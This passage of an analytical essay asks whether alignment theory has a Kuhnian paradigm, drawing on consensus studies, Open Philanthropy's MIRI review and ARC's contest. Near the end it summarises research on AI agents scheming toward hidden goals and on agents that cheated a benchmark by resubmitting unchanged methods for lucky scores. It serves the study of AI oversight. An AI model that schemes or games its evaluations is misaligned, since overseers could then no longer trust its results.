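MIRI and ARC disagree mainly about the order of work. Christiano and colleagues think it is hard even to predict what one wants from a solution before facing a concrete situation that needs one. A reporter that answered every plain question about the vault would satisfy them, although it might not give sensible answers about carbon-14. People have disputed whether ARC can avoid such questions. A participant in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* asked where a system's information about human values would come from if its training data contained only answers to objective questions. Another replied that it would come from the assumption that a true boundary exists. That reply would hardly satisfy someone who wants a formula,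 because the formula would have to specify where the boundary lies.

The conflict between ARC and natural latents might be easier to resolve. If someone proved that a certain kind of training always produces natural concepts, the breaker could no longer describe a network trained that way that lacks them. ARC could then use Wentworth's regularity as a guarantee, though only for facts that people can recover from the observables.

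## Evidence on whether researchers agree about successes

The exchanges between Soares, Christiano and Wentworth show that prominent theorists can disagree about what a result is worth, but not how common such disagreement is or whether it is unusual for a science. For more than fifty years, sociologists have studied how common such disagreement is in other fields.

### Measuring consensus

In 1972 Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published a survey of professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. The respondents ranked these fields, along with biology, economics and psychology, by how much consensus each had about its laws, theories and methods. Respondents from different fields gave much the same ranking, with physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. The social scientists also reported less agreement about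 what to teach and what to require for a degree.

Pfeffer describes the survey in the article where he urged his colleagues to enforce agreement. He concedes that the survey may measure perceived consensus rather than actual consensus. This would be a serious problem in a survey of alignment theorists, who are used to calling their field pre-paradigmatic and would probably repeat the label.

Other researchers therefore looked for signs of agreement that could be measured without asking people. If members of a field agree on their terms, they should need fewer words to explain them, so their dissertations should be shorter. They should also be able to build one course on another, so their chains of prerequisites should be longer. For Lodahl and Gordon's seven fields, a scale made from such indicators correlated with the survey at more than 0.8.

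A different measure, based on how recent a paper's references are, proved less reliable. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) reports that later work showed the measure's results reflected how fast a literature was growing. AI safety has grown quickly, so it might look like a mature science by this measure.

Evans and colleagues propose counting words instead. They took about 168,000 articles in eight disciplines and measured how far each discipline concentrates on a few terms. If a term w makes up a share p of the text, the measure is the entropy:

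H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

A discipline that used 1,000 terms equally often would score about 10 bits, and one that used only 100 would score 6.6. The natural sciences consistently had more concentrated vocabularies than the social sciences. But the method would not detect people using one word in different senses, like the physicist and the chemist who disagreed about whether helium is a molecule. Nearly all alignment theorists write about "agents", so their vocabulary could appear concentrated even if they disagreed about what an agent is.

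### Physicists disagree about new work too

The sociologist Stephen Cole (1983) doubted that agreement separates the natural from the social sciences. *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* combines seven years of his own comparisons. He found consensus on the core of a discipline, the few theories that its undergraduate textbooks present. At the research frontier, where people judge new work, he found about as little consensus in physics as in sociology.

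Part of his evidence came from an experiment with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which he published in 1981 with Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected grant proposals in each of three areas (chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics) and sent all 150 to new reviewers, about four per proposal. For a quarter of the proposals, one set of reviewers placed the proposal in the top half of its area and the other placed it in the bottom half. Coin tosses would have produced a mismatch half the time, so Cole and his co-authors concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on its merits and half on chance. Garfield (1993), in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, found it one of the most surprising results that reviewers agreed no more in physics than in the social sciences.

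Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to the talk of luck. Reviewers who disagree may each have good reasons, and he thought science needs some of this disagreement. He also argued that the "reversals" were only a dramatic way to present an ordinary correlation. The two sets of average ratings had correlations of 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.62 in solid-state physics and 0.66 in economics. If ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of proposals that change halves is:

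arccos(r) / π

For r = 0.62 this is 29 percent, close to what the experiment found. Using more reviewers would also have improved agreement, as Harnad pointed out. With m times as many reviewers, the correlation between the averages should rise to:

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Twelve reviewers per proposal instead of four would raise 0.62 to 0.83, but 19 percent of proposals would still change halves.

Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, later compared nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines on features that should depend on consensus, such as length, number of authors and how many references papers share. Biology mostly fell between the physical and the social sciences, which suggests that consensus declines gradually from the physical to the social sciences. These findings are compatible with Cole's, because physicists could share more background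 than sociologists and still disagree as much about which new projects deserve funding.

Disagreement between two experts about a new theorem in alignment is therefore weak evidence about the maturity of their field. Solid-state physicists clearly have a paradigm, and they disagreed about new proposals as much as economists did. Agreement about older results is what distinguishes a mature field. Such agreement is hard to look for in alignment theory, where almost all the work is recent and there is no standard undergraduate textbook.

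Consensus also affects how a field distributes its money. Pfeffer cites a study of NSF grants, which found that in fields with less consensus, a university benefited more from having one of its own people on the advisory board, even after allowing for the size and quality of its departments. Alignment theory is a small field in which funders, reviewers and applicants often know one another, so its grants are doubtful evidence of what its members would agree on if they judged independently.

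### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The most thorough outside assessment of alignment theory on record is from 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI submitted five recent results in agent foundations, four of them about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Each of the four written papers was read by two of these advisers and one or two outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter for safety.

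| Work | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about a system like itself, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar | Technically impressive, and something relatively few computer scientists could do |
| A draft by Kosoy on approximating the answers to hard problems | Very mixed |
| Two papers on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and others | Technically nontrivial but unimpressive |
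| Logical induction, not yet written up | No outside review; only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation |

Overall, the advisers thought that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016).

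The paper that most impressed its reviewer was in automated theorem proving, an established field with its own conferences and its own standard of difficulty. A specialist could apply that standard without having any view about AI risk. The papers on logical uncertainty had no comparable group of specialists to judge them.

One or two outside readers per paper is also very few. The NSF figures imply that in solid-state physics, the ratings of two independent pairs of reviewers would have a correlation of only about 0.45, and that about 35 percent of proposals would be rated in the top half by one pair and the bottom half by the other. Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals, but a different pair of academics could well have ranked MIRI's papers differently.

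MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss it. Soares, then its executive director, gave an 8 percent chance that outside reviewers would call one of the logical uncertainty papers good, and a 20 percent chance for the other. MIRI's staff agreed afterward that the proofs were easy, and said that Garrabrant had finished one in less than a week. In their view, the achievement was noticing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflict, which later led to logical induction. The reviewers had judged how hard the theorems were to prove, while MIRI valued finding out which theorems to prove.

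One critic replied that this defense made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic added that Dewey had worked with MIRI before, and if he was still unconvinced after 100 hours, it was hard to see who would be convinced.

MIRI's prediction is awkward because, if it was right, the review could not have told anyone much. Suppose that reviewers praise real progress 8 percent of the time, as Soares expected for one paper, and praise work without any progress 2 percent of the time (a made-up figure). Someone who starts out thinking that progress is as likely as not should respond to an unfavorable review by lowering the probability to:

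0.92 / (0.92 + 0.98) = 48 percent

A favorable review should raise it to:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 80 percent

By this reasoning, a single enthusiast should count for more than a whole panel of unimpressed readers.

In its next decision, in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained skeptical on balance, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area since its previous decision, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

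However, a single favorable review is weaker evidence when many people were asked. With the figures above, the chance that at least one of 20 reviewers would praise work containing no progress is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If the work contains real progress, the chance is about 81 percent. Knowing only that at least one reviewer praised the work should raise the probability of real progress from 50 to about 71 percent.

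Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better than the other advisers. But he had also collaborated with MIRI and may have come to share its assumptions. If only people close to a program can see its merits, outsiders cannot tell whether those people understand it better or have adopted its assumptions.

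### A contest with a single judge

In early 2022 ARC ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter for its imaginary vault. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's researchers judged the entries, mostly by looking for a counterexample to each one. They reported that several entries contained ideas new to them, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. They had not expected the proposals to converge so much.

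That convergence is some evidence that ARC had turned a vague worry into something like a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Outsiders who had read the report could tell what kind of answer was acceptable, and many tried the same approaches as ARC's staff. But Kuhn's puzzles are also assured to have a solution, and Christiano thought there was only about an even chance of one in the worst case.

ARC both set the contest problem and judged the answers, so the contest is not evidence of agreement between programs. A better experiment would have been to have judges from MIRI, Wentworth's program and academic learning theory rank the same entries, and then compare their rankings. Even a modest correlation would be some evidence of agreement, because the correlation among physicists was only about 0.6.

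### Citing a result and copying it

Researchers may cite a paper only to show that they know the literature. When they use it as an exemplar, they adapt its solution to a new problem, as Bernoulli did with Huygens's pendulum. A citation count doesn't distinguish these uses, so one has to look at what the later work takes from the earlier.

Logical induction has at least one descendant of the second kind. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, together with Demski, published a theory of rational choice for agents with limited computing power. Their agent faces a series of decisions instead of mathematical claims. Hypotheses replace the traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A rational agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that promises more than the agent otherwise expects to get, and must follow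 those that deliver the promised reward. The theory keeps the idea that a reasoner need only do as well as efficient rivals, and applies it to choices and games. Oesterheld and Conitzer came from outside MIRI and Demski from within it, so the theory shows the method spreading through a collaborator.

The 2026 follow-up to the world-model theorem fits Kuhn's account of normal science because it extends an accepted solution to a harder case. But the theorem is recent, and one extension does not show that other alignment programs have adopted it.

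There is less evidence of agreement about natural latents. Soares and others have studied the mathematics closely, but it is hard to find a researcher outside Wentworth's circle who has used the translation theorem to solve a different problem. The theorem was published only in 2025, and exemplars can take longer than that to spread. Researchers outside ARC have also worked on its no-coincidence conjecture, but the conjecture is still an open problem, so there is no solution yet for others to copy.

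Researchers outside alignment seem most likely to take up results that fit an existing academic field. A complexity theorist can work on ARC's conjecture without accepting ARC's plan for alignment. Outside work is therefore ambiguous evidence of agreement about successes, because a researcher may use a theorem for its mathematical interest and have no opinion about whether it helps with alignment.

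### What critics from other programs dispute

When theorists criticize one another's programs in public, they rarely claim that a proof is wrong. In their 2022 exchange over ARC's plan, Soares and Christiano disagreed about what a plan has to deal with before its results can matter, not about a finished result.

The advisers' verdict on MIRI was partly a disagreement of this kind and partly a forecast. Their strongest shared doubt was conditional on deep learning leading to transformative AI within 20 years, and some of them thought that versions of MIRI's research could be valuable if pursued effectively. Two people can therefore share a standard and still rate agent foundations very differently, if one expects powerful AI soon and the other does not.

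Some people in the field have suggested asking researchers directly whether a program would make a real contribution to alignment if it succeeded, rather than which program is most promising. Researchers who agree on this but differ about the odds of success have an ordinary scientific disagreement. If they also disagree about whether success would be a contribution, they probably have different standards. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of alignment theorists such questions.

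### Could written norms create agreement?

Navaie (2026) proposes an explicit code of research norms in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, usually on average. Navaie argues that alignment researchers need stricter evidence because they have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. The code has eight principles, including independent verification and structured accounts of uncertainty. It also includes a rubric for scoring papers and graded disclosure levels for dangerous or confidential information.

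As a first step, he scored ten alignment papers himself for five practices.

| Practice | Share of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 40% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% |
| Independent verification | 0% |
| Stating remaining risks or uncertainty | 90% |
| Complete reporting | 10% |

Navaie puts the most weight on the third row. None of the ten papers passed, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval extending to 27.8 percent, and he takes this to show that independent verification cannot be common. But the interval allows for more than a quarter of papers, which is not a negligible share. The measure is also strict, since a paper passes only if it cites a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim. A new paper may fail because nobody has had time to replicate it.

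None of the ten papers was alignment theory. Four were about training with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Independent verification means something different for a theorem, because any competent reader can check the proof. Outsiders find it hard to verify that the theorem solves a problem worth solving, and requiring replication would not help with that.

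In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie reports an agreement score of κ = 0.79 for the rubric. If pₒ is the share of judgments on which raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, the usual definition is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If raters would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.79 means they agree on about 90 percent of judgments. This is far better agreement than reviewers of physics proposals usually reach. But the raters were judging how well a paper documents its claims, which is an easier question than whether it has succeeded. Navaie himself says that the code makes claims open to inspection but does not certify that any system is safe.

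If Kuhn was right that exemplars come before rules, a code like this will not unite the programs. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth could all satisfy it by stating their assumptions perfectly and still not want to build on one another's results. The code would also have to favor one side in some of their disputes. Its demand for worst-case evidence suits ARC and the researchers working on debate, who already reason about adversaries, better than it suits natural latents, where the theorem's error bound is an average. Theorists who disagree about standards might continue the same argument over the code's wording.

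DARPA's speech contests are the best counterexample, but their written rule worked because anyone could check the results. Navaie's code regulates how researchers report evidence, and it cannot give them a comparable way to check whether an alignment method works.

A norm requiring researchers to state in advance which result would count against their program could still help outsiders tell whether a later dispute was about the evidence. MIRI's predictions before the 2016 review had some of this value because they showed that MIRI did not regard the reviewers' reaction as a test of its work. That claim would have been much less convincing if MIRI had made it only afterward.

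### Applying the four tests

The electrical case suggested four tests. The first is whether groups name the same solved problems, and there is no direct evidence on it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to name its own best results, but nobody seems to have asked MIRI to name ARC's, or ARC to name MIRI's. An inexpensive survey could ask twenty people in each program to list three problems that alignment theorists outside their own group have solved, then check whether any result appears on most lists. The questions would have to ask for particular results, because Lodahl and Gordon's experience suggests that a general question about consensus mostly measures reputation.

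The evidence is better on whether the disputes concern answers or standards. Critics have mostly accepted one another's theorems and questioned their relevance, as people with different standards do. But the 2016 review shows that differing forecasts about AI explain some of the disagreement, and nobody has measured how much. If they explain most of it, the programs' standards may be more similar than their public arguments suggest.

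Outsiders have recognized technical merit in some work in alignment theory. A specialist in theorem proving recognized the skill in one of MIRI's papers, a machine learning researcher was enthusiastic about logical induction, and reviewers at a leading conference accepted the world-model theorem. Only the machine learning researcher's review clearly affected how anyone valued a theory program's approach to alignment, and Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained skeptical after it.

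A few people are known to have adopted results from rival groups, but nobody has published a count of who moved between programs and why. The moves that are easy to see have other explanations. For example, MIRI's agent foundations researchers went elsewhere after MIRI stopped employing them, so their leaving isn't evidence either way about whether a rival's result had persuaded them. It would be useful to track people who changed programs and check whether their next papers use the result that supposedly attracted them.

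## Whether Kuhn's account fits a field with a practical goal

Eighteenth-century electricians could set aside questions that were too hard for them. Franklin could not explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other, and nobody was harmed as a result. Alignment researchers are less free to do this. If companies build AI systems more capable than people, someone has to find out whether those systems will do what their developers intend, and the time available depends on the companies' schedules. Kuhn's account of physics and chemistry may therefore be a poor guide to alignment.

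Kuhn himself wrote that "the really pressing problems", such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. A paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems that they cannot state in terms of its concepts and instruments. Kuhn thought this insulation helps explain why normal science seems to advance so fast, because scientists spend most of their time on questions they can expect to answer if they are clever enough.

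Engineers, many doctors and most theologians have to take on urgent problems whether or not the tools to solve them exist. Kuhn noted that social scientists, too, often defend their choice of topic, such as the causes of the business cycle, chiefly by the social importance of a solution. He implied that such groups should be expected to solve problems more slowly than natural scientists. Alignment theorists also usually defend their topics by importance, so by Kuhn's reasoning they should be expected to progress slowly even if they are as able as physicists.

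Kuhn also made an exception for medicine, technology and law when he described how professions form. In the sciences, specialist journals and societies have usually appeared when a group first accepted a paradigm. Medicine, technology and law exist mainly to meet a need outside the profession, so they can acquire the same institutions without a paradigm. The institutes, fellowships and conferences that alignment researchers have set up are therefore weak evidence that the field has one.

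External needs do not prevent a field from becoming a science, however. Kuhn mentioned that the need for calendar reform helped turn an anomaly in astronomy into an acute crisis in Copernicus's time, and that crafts such as metallurgy gave early scientists facts that casual observers would have missed. Alignment theorists can also partly insulate themselves from external needs by working on questions they have a chance of answering, as ARC does with random networks. They then have to show that the answers bear on the urgent problem, which scientists in mature fields rarely have to do.

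### Five reasons to think Kuhn overrated

adamshimi (2024), in *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, urged LessWrong readers to study Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer to learn how a science begins. One reader answered, in the comments on *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, that the community had overrated the idea of a pre-paradigmatic science compared with case studies of complex engineering, such as the Apollo program. The reader gave five reasons.

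One reason was that Kuhn's ideas have no clear empirical support beyond his own case studies. Sociologists have provided some of that support by measuring consensus with surveys and word counts. Their results confirm that natural scientists agree more than social scientists do, but don't test whether agreement arises the way Kuhn described. Another reason was that terms like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstanding, which is hard to dispute.

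The reader also expected theories of agents to look more like biology than physics, with few simple laws and much work left after researchers understand the outline. Kuhn is of limited help here, since he took his evidence only from the physical sciences. He did so partly because he knew them best, though he believed the history of biology would support him too. David Chapman, quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), says philosophers have since made a lot of progress in working out what Kuhn got right and wrong.

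Another reason was that researchers had no artificial agents to study until recently, so they could not develop theories with testable predictions. The reader thought Kuhn's scheme fits interpretability, where people can already experiment on AI systems, better than it fits alignment as a whole.

The last and most important reason is that AI safety researchers want to produce a particular artifact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared frame can disagree completely about ends, including what it means to explain something, but the reader argued that people in AI safety agree much more about ends and are confused about means. If that is right, the theory programs' different standards may be no worse than engineers disagreeing about which part of a rocket to build first.

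Part of alignment theory may fit neither description. In *Empirical vs Mathematical Joints of Nature*, Alex and Elizabeth point out that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, so it is unclear what having a paradigm would mean for it. They consider whether a paradigm is just a set of methods that people generally agree are successful at solving problems. A branch of mathematics could have a paradigm in that sense, but the people working in it would still need to agree on what counts as solving a problem.

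### Does a shared end supply a standard?

An example in Kuhn's book shows that a shared goal can give a field a common measure of progress. For centuries people regarded painting as a cumulative discipline because they assumed that its goal was to represent nature. Critics such as Pliny and Vasari recorded a series of inventions, from foreshortening to modeling forms with light and shade, that made better representations possible. After painters renounced that goal, people no longer grouped painting with the sciences and crafts. While painters held it, though, the measure was easy to apply, because anyone could compare a painting with its subject and see whether a new technique had helped.

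The Apollo engineers had a clear end too, and they could calculate how much each part contributed to it. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed u and burns fuel until its mass falls from m₀ to m₁, its speed changes by:

Δv = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

A spacecraft orbiting the earth needs about 3.1 kilometers per second of extra speed to reach the moon. With an exhaust speed of 3.0 kilometers per second, typical of a kerosene engine, propellant must make up 64 percent of the starting mass. At 4.1 kilometers per second, which hydrogen engines can reach, the share falls to 53 percent. An engineer who improved an engine could therefore calculate how much the improvement would help the mission, and a colleague who preferred another design would get the same answer.

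MIRI, ARC and Kosoy all want powerful AI to be safe, but they judge the translation theorem for natural latents differently. By MIRI's standard, it is a candidate for a missing definition. By ARC's, it doesn't address the hard case. By Kosoy's, it becomes useful only after someone proves something about learning. No equation connects a theorem about agents to a safe AI system, so a theorist has to assume what future systems will be like, which other problems people will have solved, and how much time remains. Theorists disagree about all of these, so they can agree on the goal and still have no common standard for intermediate results.

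Doctors have had a milder version of this problem. They agree that patients should live longer, but they often judge treatments by signs that appear sooner. In the 1980s many patients who had survived a heart attack took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that more patients died on some of these drugs than on a placebo. Doctors had agreed on the goal and still used a bad intermediate standard, but because they agreed, they knew to count deaths when they tested it. Alignment theorists cannot yet run an equivalent trial on the systems that worry them most.

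### Paradigms for building things

Scholars have also adapted Kuhn's idea to technology. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a model of a technology together with the specific problems the model poses. For example, engineers who accept the microprocessor as their model try to increase its computing capacity and reduce its size. Dosi called the resulting series of improvements a technological trajectory. A technological paradigm guides the choice of problems much as an exemplar does in science, but the results have to work as products.

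Richard Nelson, another economist, observed that such paradigms are much more powerful in some fields than in others. He suggested that their power depends largely on whether people can control and replicate the technology, and on how strong the supporting sciences are. Deep learning fits Dosi's description well, since its users share a model and know which improvements to pursue. Alignment theorists who study systems that nobody has built can't control or replicate those systems, so Nelson would not expect these theorists to have a strong technological paradigm.

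Some alignment researchers use the related notion of a design paradigm, meaning a space of possible blueprints and a way of reasoning about what one could build from them. The choice of a design paradigm affects which artifacts will exist, whereas scientific paradigms do not change the laws of nature. Design paradigms also commit people to less than scientific paradigms do. Car designers and locomotive designers, for example, use much of the same science and have no reason to convert one another.

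Three criteria help to compare design paradigms:

- Adaptivity: designers have good reason to believe that the artifact will work over a stated range of conditions. A car should work in the rain but need not work under water. A powerful AI system must also not modify itself into something that the paradigm can no longer describe.
- Economy: the artifact is worth the resources it uses.
- Controllability: people can adjust what it does.

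These criteria can show what a dispute is about. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many limited services instead of a single agent. Some critics expect the services to become an agent anyway, which is an objection about adaptivity. Others doubt the proposal's controllability because they think the services responsible for security would themselves be agents that need alignment. Critics who expect agents to outperform services with the same resources are objecting to the proposal's economy. A critic can hold any one of these views without the others.

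The criteria also make some of the theory programs look less like rivals. Kosoy's regret bounds concern adaptivity, because they cover a stated class of environments, and Christiano's demand that a method be competitive concerns economy. One design could need both. But all three criteria require good reasons to believe that the artifact will work as intended, and theorists disagree about what counts as a good reason, a question car designers can settle on a test track.

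### The claim that nobody can solve alignment

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment has no solution to find. It compares alignment to marriage, parenting and geopolitics. No one expects a paper to solve geopolitical stability, because countries have to keep negotiating it. On the essay's account, alignment will also need continual adjustment, because people and AI systems will both keep changing.

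Another question is whose wishes the system should follow. Individual users may want harmful things, shareholders may want profit at other people's expense, and majorities may oppress minorities. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and philosophers have not found an objective morality that anyone could specify. If these candidates conflict, researchers agree on the goal of "safe AI" only until they have to specify what it means.

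One commenter replied that a system generally competent at managing and negotiating such conditions would itself be the solution. The commenter thought the question of whom to align with was either outside the technical problem or one of the questions a complete solution must answer.

Control engineers give some support to this reply, because they prove theorems about tasks that never end. Suppose a room drifts from its target temperature by at most D degrees an hour, and a controller removes a fraction k of the current error each hour. If eₜ is the error after t hours and dₜ is the drift, then:

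eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + dₜ

In the long run the error stays within D/k. If the drift is one degree and the controller removes half the error, the room stays within two degrees of its target. The controller has to keep working forever, but the engineer has solved the design problem.

The guarantee depends on a correct thermometer. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the controller will keep the room two degrees too warm. The essay is right that alignment may require endless maintenance, but this does not make "solving alignment" a category mistake. A solution could be a proven method of maintenance, provided that someone can measure how far the system has strayed.

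### Why practice is slow to correct theory

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute treat the difficulty of measuring this as central to the problem. They ask what would happen if developers used AI agents to do alignment research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that such estimates could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

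It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a result implies for the safety of a new system is fuzzy, and people may repeatedly make the same mistakes about it. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Iteration eventually corrects such errors in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, but in alignment, developers might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system.

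Researchers also have to combine many results whose errors may be related. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that a system is or is not scheming. Ten studies all clear it. Each would always clear a safe system and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to:

(1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1 percent

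But suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how AI systems work, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that they would clear any system if it is. The chance that all ten clear a scheming system is then 0.1 + 0.9/1024, or about 0.101, and the probability of scheming is:

0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9.2 percent

Each study may be a good piece of work, but anyone who overlooks the shared assumption will underestimate the danger about ninetyfold.

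Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse with AI researchers, whose outputs may share the flaws of a common training process. Training for human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. They look to methods such as debate for help, but find that existing protocols have no good way to recombine correlated, uncertain evidence. Irving, who helped to invent debate, is one of the paper's four authors. A shared practical goal can still matter, then, because it gave him and his colleagues a reason to ask for something that an honest winning strategy does not provide by itself.

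Chang's history of the thermometer offers some hope that people can build a measure before they have a theory. Early researchers wanted events that always happen at the same temperature so that they could compare instruments, but they had no thermometer to check that the temperature was the same. Even boiling turned out to be several processes that happen at different temperatures. They started with imperfect fixed points and corrected them as they went. Mistakes about the boiling point did little harm, but alignment researchers could improve their measures this way only on systems whose failures they can survive.

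### Ten failures with agreed measures

Automation looks much more promising where researchers already have measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small language model, tested them, and read one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

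The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. If a model's original score is s₀, its new score is s, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the possible improvement on one benchmark is:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well while neglecting a benchmark. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and it kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

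For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

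The agents did something close to Kuhn's normal science. They mostly produced variations on solutions already prominent in the literature. For example, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Like speech researchers after DARPA's contests, the agents had exemplars to copy and benchmarks that limited what counted as success. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

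About 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, which one of them described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Reviewers could recognize this as cheating because the study had set its rules in advance. Cheating is harder to define for an agent asked to resolve a confusion about agency.

The study does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, and it cites their argument as a reason for choosing failures with preset measures. Its introduction lists eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the honest reporter, among hard-to-supervise tasks, and its limitations section says the results may not extend to such tasks. Researchers in several theory programs recognize eliciting latent knowledge as their own problem, but nobody has a benchmark for it that they would all accept.

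### What cheap proofs would change

Theorems seem to be an exception, because proof is a crisp task. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which AI models produced compelling but false proofs. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can catch those, but it cannot check whether the definitions in the theorem mean what the theorist intended. If machines can produce correct proofs easily, theorists will have more results than they can read and will have to decide which deserve attention.

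Alignment theorists agree least on that question. The MIRI paper that most impressed outside reviewers in 2016 was one that few computer scientists could have written. If machines make difficult proofs easy, reviewers will no longer learn much about a person from the difficulty of the proof they submit, and the field will lose one of the few standards its programs share with outsiders.

Quantity also makes selection harder. Suppose a reader picks out 80 percent of the theorems that matter and mistakenly picks 10 percent of those that don't. If 30 percent of theorems matter, about 77 percent of her choices will be good ones. If machines add so many minor results that only 3 percent matter, the figure falls to:

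(0.8 × 0.03) / (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 20 percent

She could avoid this by choosing the questions herself, but then the machines would work on what members of her program think matters. Members of each program could accumulate theorems quickly and regard them all as progress, while members of the other programs would have even less time to read them.

Machines that could prove theorems easily would help most where researchers have said what results would change their minds. If a machine refuted ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for a nontrivial reason, ARC would, by its own account, have grounds to change direction. A proof that no algorithm can meet one of Kosoy's desiderata would count just as clearly against that desideratum. In agent foundations, a machine could quickly derive the consequences of a proposed definition, including absurd ones that should rule it out. Researchers would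 still have to judge whether a definition that passed this test had removed the confusion.

Machines could also prove results that connect different research programs. Theorists now have little incentive to work on such results. For example, the natural latents theorem would be more useful to learning theorists if someone proved how quickly a learner's translation errors shrink, but a person who attempts this now may spend months on a lemma that neither group of theorists considers part of its own work. If a machine could make the attempt for a few dollars, theorists could find out which of their results fit together without first agreeing on whose problem is more important.
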